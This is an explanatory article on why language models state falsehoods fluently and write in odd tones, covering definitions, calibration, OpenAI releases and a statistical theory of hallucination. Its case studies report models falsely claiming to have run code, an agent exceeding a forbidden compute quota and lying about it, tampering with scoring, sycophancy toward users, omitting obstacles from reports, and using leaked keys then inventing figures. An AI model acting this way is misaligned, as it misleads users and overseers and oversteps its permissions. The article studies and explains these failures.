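# Factual errors and odd tone in new language models: causes, hands-on testing and measurement

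## What does it mean for a model to be loose with facts or odd in tone?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look things up, summarise documents, draft letters and write software. People often complain that the models state false things as confidently as true ones, and that their tone can be odd, whether stiff, gushing, clipped or full of pet phrases, even when every fact is right. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies have spent years making models more accurate but have not eliminated errors, and that chatbots still encourage people to mistake a polished answer for a correct one. In *AI #176 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that AI prose,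 especially Claude's, was getting harder to ignore and was often difficult to read.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer collects a vast amount of text and trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. After millions of sentences, the model assigns a reasonable probability to "right", "around" and "back", and a low one to "banana". When someone uses the finished model, it picks one of the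 probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It learns a good deal about the world because prediction requires it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of how multiplication works. But nobody labels the sentences in the training text as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) stresses that the model sees only examples of fluent language.

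A base model also answers questions only by accident. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. It supplied George W. Bush, then rambled on about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Lambert gave the same words to Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, and got two tidy sentences naming Bush and the dates of his presidency. Both models produced the correct name, but only Tülu 3 405B stayed on the subject.

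Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. A crude version needs no training at all. As Marks and colleagues explain, a developer can lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the base model continue the Assistant's part. Developers get much better results by changing the weights, usually with three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training, but on carefully written examples of instructions and good responses.
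- Preference training rewards the answers that people or grading models like better. In the classic form, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sets out, human annotators rank several responses to one prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

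Lambert associates fine-tuning mainly with format and preference training mainly with style, but he argues that post-training also changes how models reason, so it is not only cosmetic. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as choosing and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can imitate. On their account, the model still predicts text, but now it predicts what that character would write next.

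### Hallucination and its neighbours

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of their colleagues, Adam Tauman Kalai. In three tries, it gave three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

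Not everyone uses "hallucination" this way. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean fluent content that is wrong about the world. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 research papers with the word in their titles and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

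Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if it does not openly express doubt, so even a plain sentence with no emphasis qualifies. This definition seems right, since a plain false sentence gives the reader no cue to check it.

Outside research, people use "hallucination" even more broadly. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, relays a complaint by Mike Caulfield, who teaches methods of online fact-checking, that the term has become "nearly worthless". Caulfield wrote that it used to mean things made up out of nothing, but people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary. This matters in practice because faults that look alike in a chat window can need quite different fixes.

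*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, and newer data or a web search would fix it. In the contrasting example, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and describes the shop's unique collection of novels. This is a hallucination because the description has no basis in any source.

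A reasoning slip is an error in working out an answer from information the model already has. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may confidently answer two when asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". The word is in the question, so the error can be caught by redoing the count. The distinction between reasoning slips and invented facts is blurry, however, and Hu and colleagues class both as confidence that does not match correctness. Kim and colleagues propose a test that partly separates them, which is to reword the question without adding any hint. If some wording brings out the right answer, the model had usable knowledge and misapplied it; otherwise, the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable results.

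A model can also produce a factual error by accurately summarising a wrong source. In December 2024 Google's AI overview, the generated text above its search results, described a nonexistent film called *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, including its plot, directors and release date. The details came from a website where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels. Willison called this a hallucination, but readers objected that the model had correctly summarised the pages it was given. He agreed and instead blamed the search system around the model, which had failed to filter out an unsuitable source and still presented false information to users.

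Models can also give false reports of their own actions. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent, a model that takes actions on a computer, claims to have clicked a button that is not on the page. They count this as hallucination, and it fits the definition above. Such false reports still deserve separate treatment because checking them requires a record of what the model did, which an encyclopedia can't provide.

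Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for cases where a model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They exclude cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound sure. This distinction is hard to apply from outside because a user sees the same false sentence either way. For judging answers, a definition based on what the text presents as fact is easier to use, and the cause of a false sentence can be left to research on the model's internals.

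### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the document

Suppose a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues use this example to show that competent researchers could grade the same reply in opposite ways. A summarisation researcher would mark it as an error because it departs from the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would accept it as true.

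In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use the usual names for the two faults. A factuality error conflicts with what can be verified about the world, and a faithfulness error conflicts with the material or instructions that the user supplied. An answer can have one fault without the other. Bang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the 2024 Olympics took place according to a document that places them on Mars. The answer "Paris" would be true but unfaithful to the document, while "Mars" would be faithful but false. More often an answer has both faults, as when a summary says that a company beat analysts' expectations although the article says it missed them.

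Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring hallucinations must first specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without that, a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret. The technique might make a model more faithful to documents but no better at recalling facts, or the reverse.

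### How sure a model is, and how sure it sounds

Hu and colleagues define confidence as an estimate of the probability that a specific answer is correct. Uncertainty describes how widely probability is spread over all the possible answers. If a model gives Canberra a 90% chance of being the capital of Australia, its confidence in that answer is high and its uncertainty is low. If it gives three cities about a third each, its uncertainty is high, whichever city it names.

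Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of 100 answers that a model gives at "90% sure", 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident, and if 99 are, it is underconfident. A single wrong answer doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated model still gets ten of those hundred wrong. Calibration is also different from accuracy. A model that answers 40 questions in 100 correctly and labels every answer "40% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but it is often wrong, and its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers have formulas that summarize these comparisons in one number.

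A model's confidence can mean either its stated confidence, which is the certainty it expresses in words or as a percentage, or its internal probabilities, which are the numbers it uses to pick tokens. The two can differ. Hu and colleagues report that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time repeats the figure correctly when asked, but the probabilities it assigns to "heads" and "tails" do not match it.

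Most answers don't include a percentage showing how confident the model is, so readers rely on hedges, which are words or phrases that signal doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". Hedges are vague, but they change what an answer claims, and Liu and colleagues insist that anyone checking an answer should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true".

A model that abstains goes further and declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". A response to a factual question can therefore be right, wrong or an abstention. Terven and colleagues note that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but also provides no answers. Similarly, an agent that admits it cannot find the "Submit" button avoids a false statement but still hasn't submitted the form.

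### Register and tone

Register is the style of language suited to a situation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in tying register to circumstances such as a text's purpose, its audience, and whether it is spoken or written. News reports, research articles and conversations each have a typical mixture of grammatical features, and a text that misses the mixture can sound unnatural even when its content is correct. The study compared seven openly available models with human writers and speakers in five registers, and the models departed from the human pattern throughout. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella and Huang, 2025) found that ChatGPT shifted its style between a Wikipedia entry and a college essay, but less than people do, and that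 it favoured nouns over verbs.

Tone is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader. Lambert offers two sample replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other first acknowledges the stress, then gives much the same advice. Formatting (headings, lists, bold type and emojis) also contributes to tone. A model could answer a question about sleeping better with one sentence of advice or with a structured plan that includes a "quick wins" section.

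Odd tone is a poor fit between language and situation. A structured plan, for example, suits a handbook but looks strange in reply to a friend's text message. People will disagree about whether the tone fits more than they disagree about facts such as dates.

### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asks who first reached the South Pole, and when. The correct answer is Roald Amundsen, with four other Norwegians, on 14 December 1911. Here are three invented replies.

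- "Amundsen + 4, 14 Dec 1911. The Pole had been waiting. Quietly. Now it had company."
- "The British explorer Robert Falcon Scott and his party were the first people to reach the South Pole, arriving on 17 January 1912."
- "I'm not certain, but I think it was Ernest Shackleton, probably in 1909."

The Amundsen reply is accurate but odd in tone. A fact-checker would pass it because the name, date and head count are all right. But it shifts abruptly from clipped, telegram-like phrasing to storytelling, which nobody asking a simple question would want.

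The Scott reply is fluent but false, and by the definition above it is the only hallucination on the list. It reads like an encyclopedia entry. It also gives the correct date for Scott's arrival, which makes the false claim that he was first easier to believe.

The Shackleton reply is false but hedged. Shackleton turned back short of the Pole in January 1909, so the reply is as wrong as the one about Scott, but "I'm not certain" gives the reader a reason to check it. Both replies would score zero on a test that counts only right answers.

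Any of the three properties can change without the others. Adding "I think" to the Amundsen reply would make it too tentative, though still accurate and odd. Replacing Scott's name, nationality and date with Amundsen's would make the encyclopedia sentence true and leave it just as polished. A reader can judge the style and the hedging from the text alone, but has to check another source to find out who reached the Pole first.

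## What have people noticed when trying new models?

The South Pole replies are invented examples that keep the faults separate. In a real release, people encounter the faults together, and at first they usually report an impression, such as that the model makes things up or is tiring to read. Such impressions can be compared with test results for three OpenAI releases: the reasoning model o3 and an update to GPT-4o, both from April 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026.

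### o3 and the laptop it did not have

OpenAI released o3 alongside a smaller model, o4-mini. Both write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and can use tools such as web search and Python while doing so.

Early users found o3 clever but hard to trust, and Mowshowitz collected some of their complaints in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought o3 was the smartest model he had used, but disliked that it "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". Another user compared working with it to delegating, and said that spotting its hallucinations had become a separate skill. Mowshowitz had mentioned the problem in an earlier review of o3, but now decided that he had underestimated how serious it was.

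Transluce, a nonprofit AI research company, ran its own tests and found that o3 had a strong tendency to hallucinate, especially when writing computer code, according to Futurism. When a user questioned a result, the model often responded with another fabrication to justify the first. One such response was the MacBook Pro claim mentioned earlier, to which o3 added that it had copied the output into ChatGPT.

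o3 had no laptop, but it could have a working Python tool, and this is what makes the finding awkward for users. "I ran this code" was sometimes true, and without a record of the session a user couldn't tell when. The obvious check, asking the model how it got its answer, was the one that produced further fiction.

The figures people remember from this release come from a different kind of test, PersonQA, which consists of questions about people with answers drawn from publicly available facts. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported what it called a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, against 16% for the older reasoning model o1. TechSpot added a figure of 14.8% for o3-mini, another earlier model. Willison (2025) noted that by 21 April the card's short section on hallucinations was getting a lot of attention.

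The card also has results for SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions on many subjects. The last column here is 100 minus the other two.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
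| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |

The remainder is presumably the share of questions that the model declined to answer. If so, OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, and the PersonQA result looks less like a simple loss of knowledge. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more true claims and more false ones.

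Whether o3 is worse than o1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who checks everything anyway might prefer o3, while someone who relies on the answers would be better off with o1, which abstained on more than a third of the questions. o4-mini is more clearly worse than o1, because it got fewer PersonQA answers right and three times as many wrong. OpenAI had expected this of a smaller model, which has less knowledge of the world. It did not claim to understand the difference between o3 and o1, and wrote that "more research is needed".

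PersonQA could not have detected the MacBook claim, because it tests what a model states about other people, and Transluce's finding concerns what the model stated about its own actions. News reports treated the two as one story about hallucination. Both suggest that o3 makes things up, but the 33% doesn't confirm Transluce's finding or measure how often o3 invented an action.

In a test described elsewhere in the card, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, gave an agent 100 computing credits for an urgent training job that needed more, and told it not to modify the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent replied that it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation of why the job had succeeded. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, found that o3 tampered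 with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task, for instance by altering the timer so that its program seemed implausibly fast.

Apollo strongly nudges a model towards a goal in these tests, so its case is evidence that the behaviour can occur, but only weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI judged such behaviour relatively harmless, but wanted everyday users to know about "these discrepancies between the models' statements and actions". The company has since taken o3 out of production.

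### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

With o3, people's impressions and the measurements both indicated that something was wrong. In a case later the same month, OpenAI relied on good measurements even though its testers were uneasy.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. The usual term for this is *sycophancy*, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also gives the slang word "glazing". OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem affected substance as well as tone, because a model that agrees with everyone will eventually agree with someone who is wrong.

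By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short. The company wrote that in trying to improve the model's default personality, it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The account does not mention any doubts inside the company.

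Those doubts appear in the longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May. It describes the checks that an update had to go through before launch:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Internal experts spent time talking to the model. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks" and meant them to catch what the automated tests missed.
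- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm that a malicious user could do. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to follow progress over time and seldom to stop a launch.
- A/B tests gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B tests suggested that people liked the new version. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

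OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. (DeepLearning.AI's article makes the stronger claim that the company told the testers to focus on tone and style.) The people making the decision therefore heard that something felt wrong, but not that the model was sycophantic, and they weighed this against several favourable measurements.

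OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That seems right for this launch, but OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give such a feeling.

The A/B tests were also right in a sense, since they measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI came to believe that it had built the same preference into training by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. A rating given after one pleasant answer also can't measure the effects of flattery over weeks of use, which is what the remark about short-term feedback meant.

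Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It added sycophancy tests to its review and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not made a point of announcing this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

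### GPT-6.2 Astra and the complaint about its prose

Eighteen months later, measured results had improved further, but complaints had also grown. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra as its model for the hardest projects, along with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

Independent scores supported much of this. Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's overall index with 62 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, but cost about $4 per task on average, compared with $26.54 for Fable. Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills.

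Several well-known testers still disliked Astra. GeekPark's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, collects their verdicts. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who had already used the model as an early tester, called it basically unusable eight minutes after the launch. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and odd. He thought it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without a clear improvement. Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, wrote a long post on why he hated it.

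Much of the criticism concerned how Astra writes. Browne, Mollick, Dan Shipper (who runs the technology publication Every) and others described explanations so compressed that they were hard to follow. They also described a "house style" that made different pieces of work sound the same. Two testers even got a level with the same invented name, "Bellwether". One coincidence isn't much evidence, but the name is a reasonable one, so the testers could only notice the repetition by comparing results. Why a model would repeat a name like this is a question about its training.

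Browne tests new models on ts-rust, a project to rewrite the TypeScript programming language's software in another language, Rust. He had already spent more than $300,000 worth of tokens on it. According to Xinzhiyuan's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), Astra's test ran for seven days with no progress, and Browne called the model OpenAI's worst release ever. But he also thought it was an excellent reviewer that caught problems other models missed, world-class at 3D work and games, and extremely strong at operating a computer. He saw a marked improvement in the quality of its code as well.

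Other people were pleased with the model. Ifanr's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), whose title calls the model's bad reviews somewhat unfair, describes one user's walkable copy of Disney's Cinderella Castle, with fireworks, built using Astra. In another comparison, Astra produced a scene of a fishing boat among glaciers in about 41 minutes for $8.20, while Claude Fable 5.2 took nearly two hours and cost $81.10. Amir Mušić had Astra model and animate a mechanical hand and found the result decent but well short of stunning.

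The praise and the complaints often seem to concern different kinds of work. Many of the happy users had asked for a 3D scene, which they could judge by looking at it. The unhappy users seem more often to have had to read what the model wrote, or to steer it through a long piece of work. Scores for specific kinds of work show a similar split. On Artificial Analysis's test of 3D work, Astra came first, 150 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only in September. On the same firm's index for coding agents, Astra only equalled that predecessor, and Sol fell by three points. Mollick's sense that little had improved was therefore consistent with some of the measurements, but not with the overall ranking.

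OpenAI did not really dispute the complaint about manner. In his launch message, reproduced in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman called the new models very smart but acknowledged "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". He said OpenAI would prioritise this in its next releases. Mowshowitz judged that most of the feedback was negative, and he thought Astra can solve extremely hard problems and then struggle to work out what the user wanted. That fault is broader than odd prose, and better formatting would not fix it.

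### Leaving out the obstacle

None of the Astra scores described so far measures how it explains itself. The closest measure in OpenAI's published tests is whether it reports its work honestly, and those results got worse.

A test called Blocker Deception checks whether a model that runs into an obstacle during a coding task mentions it in its final report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra left out a known obstacle in 22.28% of the tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate had doubled in about two and a half months. In a companion test, Broken Search Tool, the model's search tool does not work, and the model can either admit that it could not look something up or write as if it had.

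OpenAI wrote in the card's opening summary that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. It named the omission of known obstacles as an exception. The similar scores did not reassure Mowshowitz (2026), who goes through the summary point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

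Another firm, the research company SemiAnalysis, got a more favorable result. It gave Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of its own benchmark, four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Both firms' results may well be right, because a model can be careful about permission and still leave an awkward detail out of its report.

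Blocker Deception and Broken Search Tool measure how models misreport their work, which is different from getting facts about the world wrong. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update to two of OpenAI's smaller models, covers hallucinations in a separate section and puts both tests under a heading about deceptive interactions with users.

Suppose an agent has to repair a payment system and can't connect to the database. It reports that it has rewritten the payment function and that the code compiles. Both statements may be true, but because the report omits the connection failure, the user comes away believing that the repair works. Strictly, this omission is not a hallucination. A model could also mention every obstacle it met and still get facts wrong, such as by stating that Scott reached the South Pole first. The 22.28% is therefore not evidence that Astra gets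 more facts wrong than its predecessor. It also doesn't measure readability, although a user who already finds the reports too compressed will have more trouble noticing that something is missing.

The two faults can overlap, however. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) summarises six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models that the company disclosed in September 2026, two months before Astra's release. In one, an internal model answering questions about companies' earnings could not find the figures. It tried to sign up for disposable email accounts, searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, and used a key it found. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. To a reader, the false figures would have looked like any other hallucination, but they followed a failed search that the model did not admit to.

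In another case, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without mentioning it. All six cases involved training runs or research models that OpenAI had not released, so they don't show how often customers would encounter such behaviour. But they make the usual advice to check a model's sources harder to rely on, because in one case unreleased models had uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they would have something to cite.

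## Why does training produce fluent statements that are false?

In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proposed a two-part explanation for errors such as a chatbot getting Kalai's birthday wrong three times. They argue that learning to predict text well leads a base model to make up some facts, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward models for guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment.

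One obvious cause is false statements in the training text, which models copy. To exclude that cause, the four researchers assume a training text with no false statements, and they show that a base model would still produce some.

### From writing to checking

To write only true statements, a model must avoid every plausible false one, so it needs some way to tell true from false. Kalai and colleagues formalize this argument by turning a language model into a checker that classifies statements as true or false.

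Take all plausible texts of some kind, such as sentences that give a person's birthday. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The base model assigns every text a probability. The checker accepts a text if that probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The researchers then test the checker on a mixture. Half of it comes from real language, which by assumption is all valid, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. They prove that:

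err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- m is the share of the test mixture that the checker gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is usually tiny, because there are far more wrong birthdays than right ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the threshold of 1/|E| and how often real text does.

The proof covers the checker's two possible mistakes. The checker accepts a false text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

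The checker can also reject valid text. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. That text makes up 15% of the test mixture, or 30% once doubled. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that 30% can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

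The extreme case is a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects them all. It classifies every false date correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true date makes up half the mixture, so m is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, so the bound is almost exact here.

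In a short talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala himself raised the objection that a model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything. The inequality accounts for this through δ. Such a model puts all its probability on one reply that is rare in real text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. A model that only recites its training text also avoids errors, but its δ is large too if much real text is missing from its training data.

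But both models predict new text badly, and pre-training penalizes that. If a model's output lands above the threshold too often, training could improve its predictions by shrinking every probability above the threshold by the same factor and rescaling the rest. OpenAI's preprint shows that δ is exactly the improvement available per small step of this kind, so a model with no such gains left has a δ of zero. This is a weak requirement, because even a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible text the same probability meets it.

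### Patterns and one-off facts

The inequality links false statements to classification errors, which researchers have studied for decades. Spelling and bracket pairing follow consistent patterns across the training text, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. OpenAI contrasts this with the task of labelling pet photographs by birthday. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to identify birthdays, because a photograph doesn't show when the animal was born.

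In a sentence about someone's birth, a model can learn the grammar, the phrase "was born on" and the fact that a month and a number come next from millions of other sentences, but it can learn the actual date only from text about that person. It can therefore learn that a date belongs there without learning which one. It then fills in a plausible date, which is why the false sentence reads as well as the true one.

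How often a base model is in this position depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their number from how many facts appear in the text exactly once.

Imagine a training text with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Fifty celebrities account for 800 of them, at 16 mentions each. The other 200 statements concern 200 people who each appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, so here it is 200/1,000, or 20%. (It is a share of statements. Of the 250 people, 80% are singletons.)

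If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200. In that case the other 999 don't contain the same fact, as they would for a celebrity. The next birthday statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20%.

If people then ask a base model for birthdays in the same proportions, about one question in five will be about someone whose birthday it has never seen. It will guess, and 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong, so about 20% of its answers will be false. A date that was absent from the training text cannot have influenced the model, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. No method of training can therefore do better than chance on these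 dates.

Models may well have memorised the 200 obituary birthdays. These singletons matter to the 20% figure only because they indicate how much else is missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that stores every date it has seen, spreads its guesses evenly over the calendar for everyone else, and is perfectly calibrated. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

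The full theorem subtracts three terms from the singleton rate: δ, 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which allows for luck in a sample of N training examples. With 364 wrong dates, no miscalibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million. The theorem would guarantee no minimum for my thousand statements, so they only illustrate the reasoning.

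Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated base model says "I don't know" only about as often as the text does and still guesses the rest of the time. By contrast, nearly all capital cities appear many times in the text, so their singleton rate is around zero. The theorem therefore predicts no minimum error rate for them, and models do rarely get them wrong.

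### An older theorem and a case it does not explain

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced the singleton result. Its example is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that wrote such sentences unprompted, with names, places and days in realistic proportions, would nearly always describe meals that never happened. If half of the sentences of this type in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of those it writes.

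Calibration here applies to whole pieces of information. A model that predicts each word from the two before it can be well calibrated word by word, but it writes mostly gibberish, so it seldom produces a plausible falsehood. Kalai and Vempala instead require that information a model produces with a given probability appears about that often in real text. Their theorem did not include prompts or a way for a model to abstain. The 2025 paper added both, and also the link to checking, which extends the argument to errors unrelated to one-off facts.

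That extension matters for references to books and articles. Made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. Yet authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala concluded that pre-training gives models no statistical reason to invent titles.

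Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself causes the errors in such cases, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The inequality still holds, since a checker built from a poor model makes many mistakes. But this explanation is less satisfying than the one for birthdays. The singleton rate can be estimated before training, whereas knowing that a model is poor at storing titles is little help in predicting how often it will fail.

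Counting letters is a clearer example of a poor model. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models receive text in tokens, here perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters awkward to count, according to OpenAI's preprint. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

The researchers list other causes, including questions unlike anything in training, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead, and problems no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a good cipher.

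### Why guessing survives post-training

The argument so far applies to base models, which few people use. Post-training reduces some kinds of error, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it often harms calibration. Vempala said in his talk on the OpenAI paper that post-training could, in principle, eliminate hallucinations. The second half of the argument is about why hallucinations persist after post-training.

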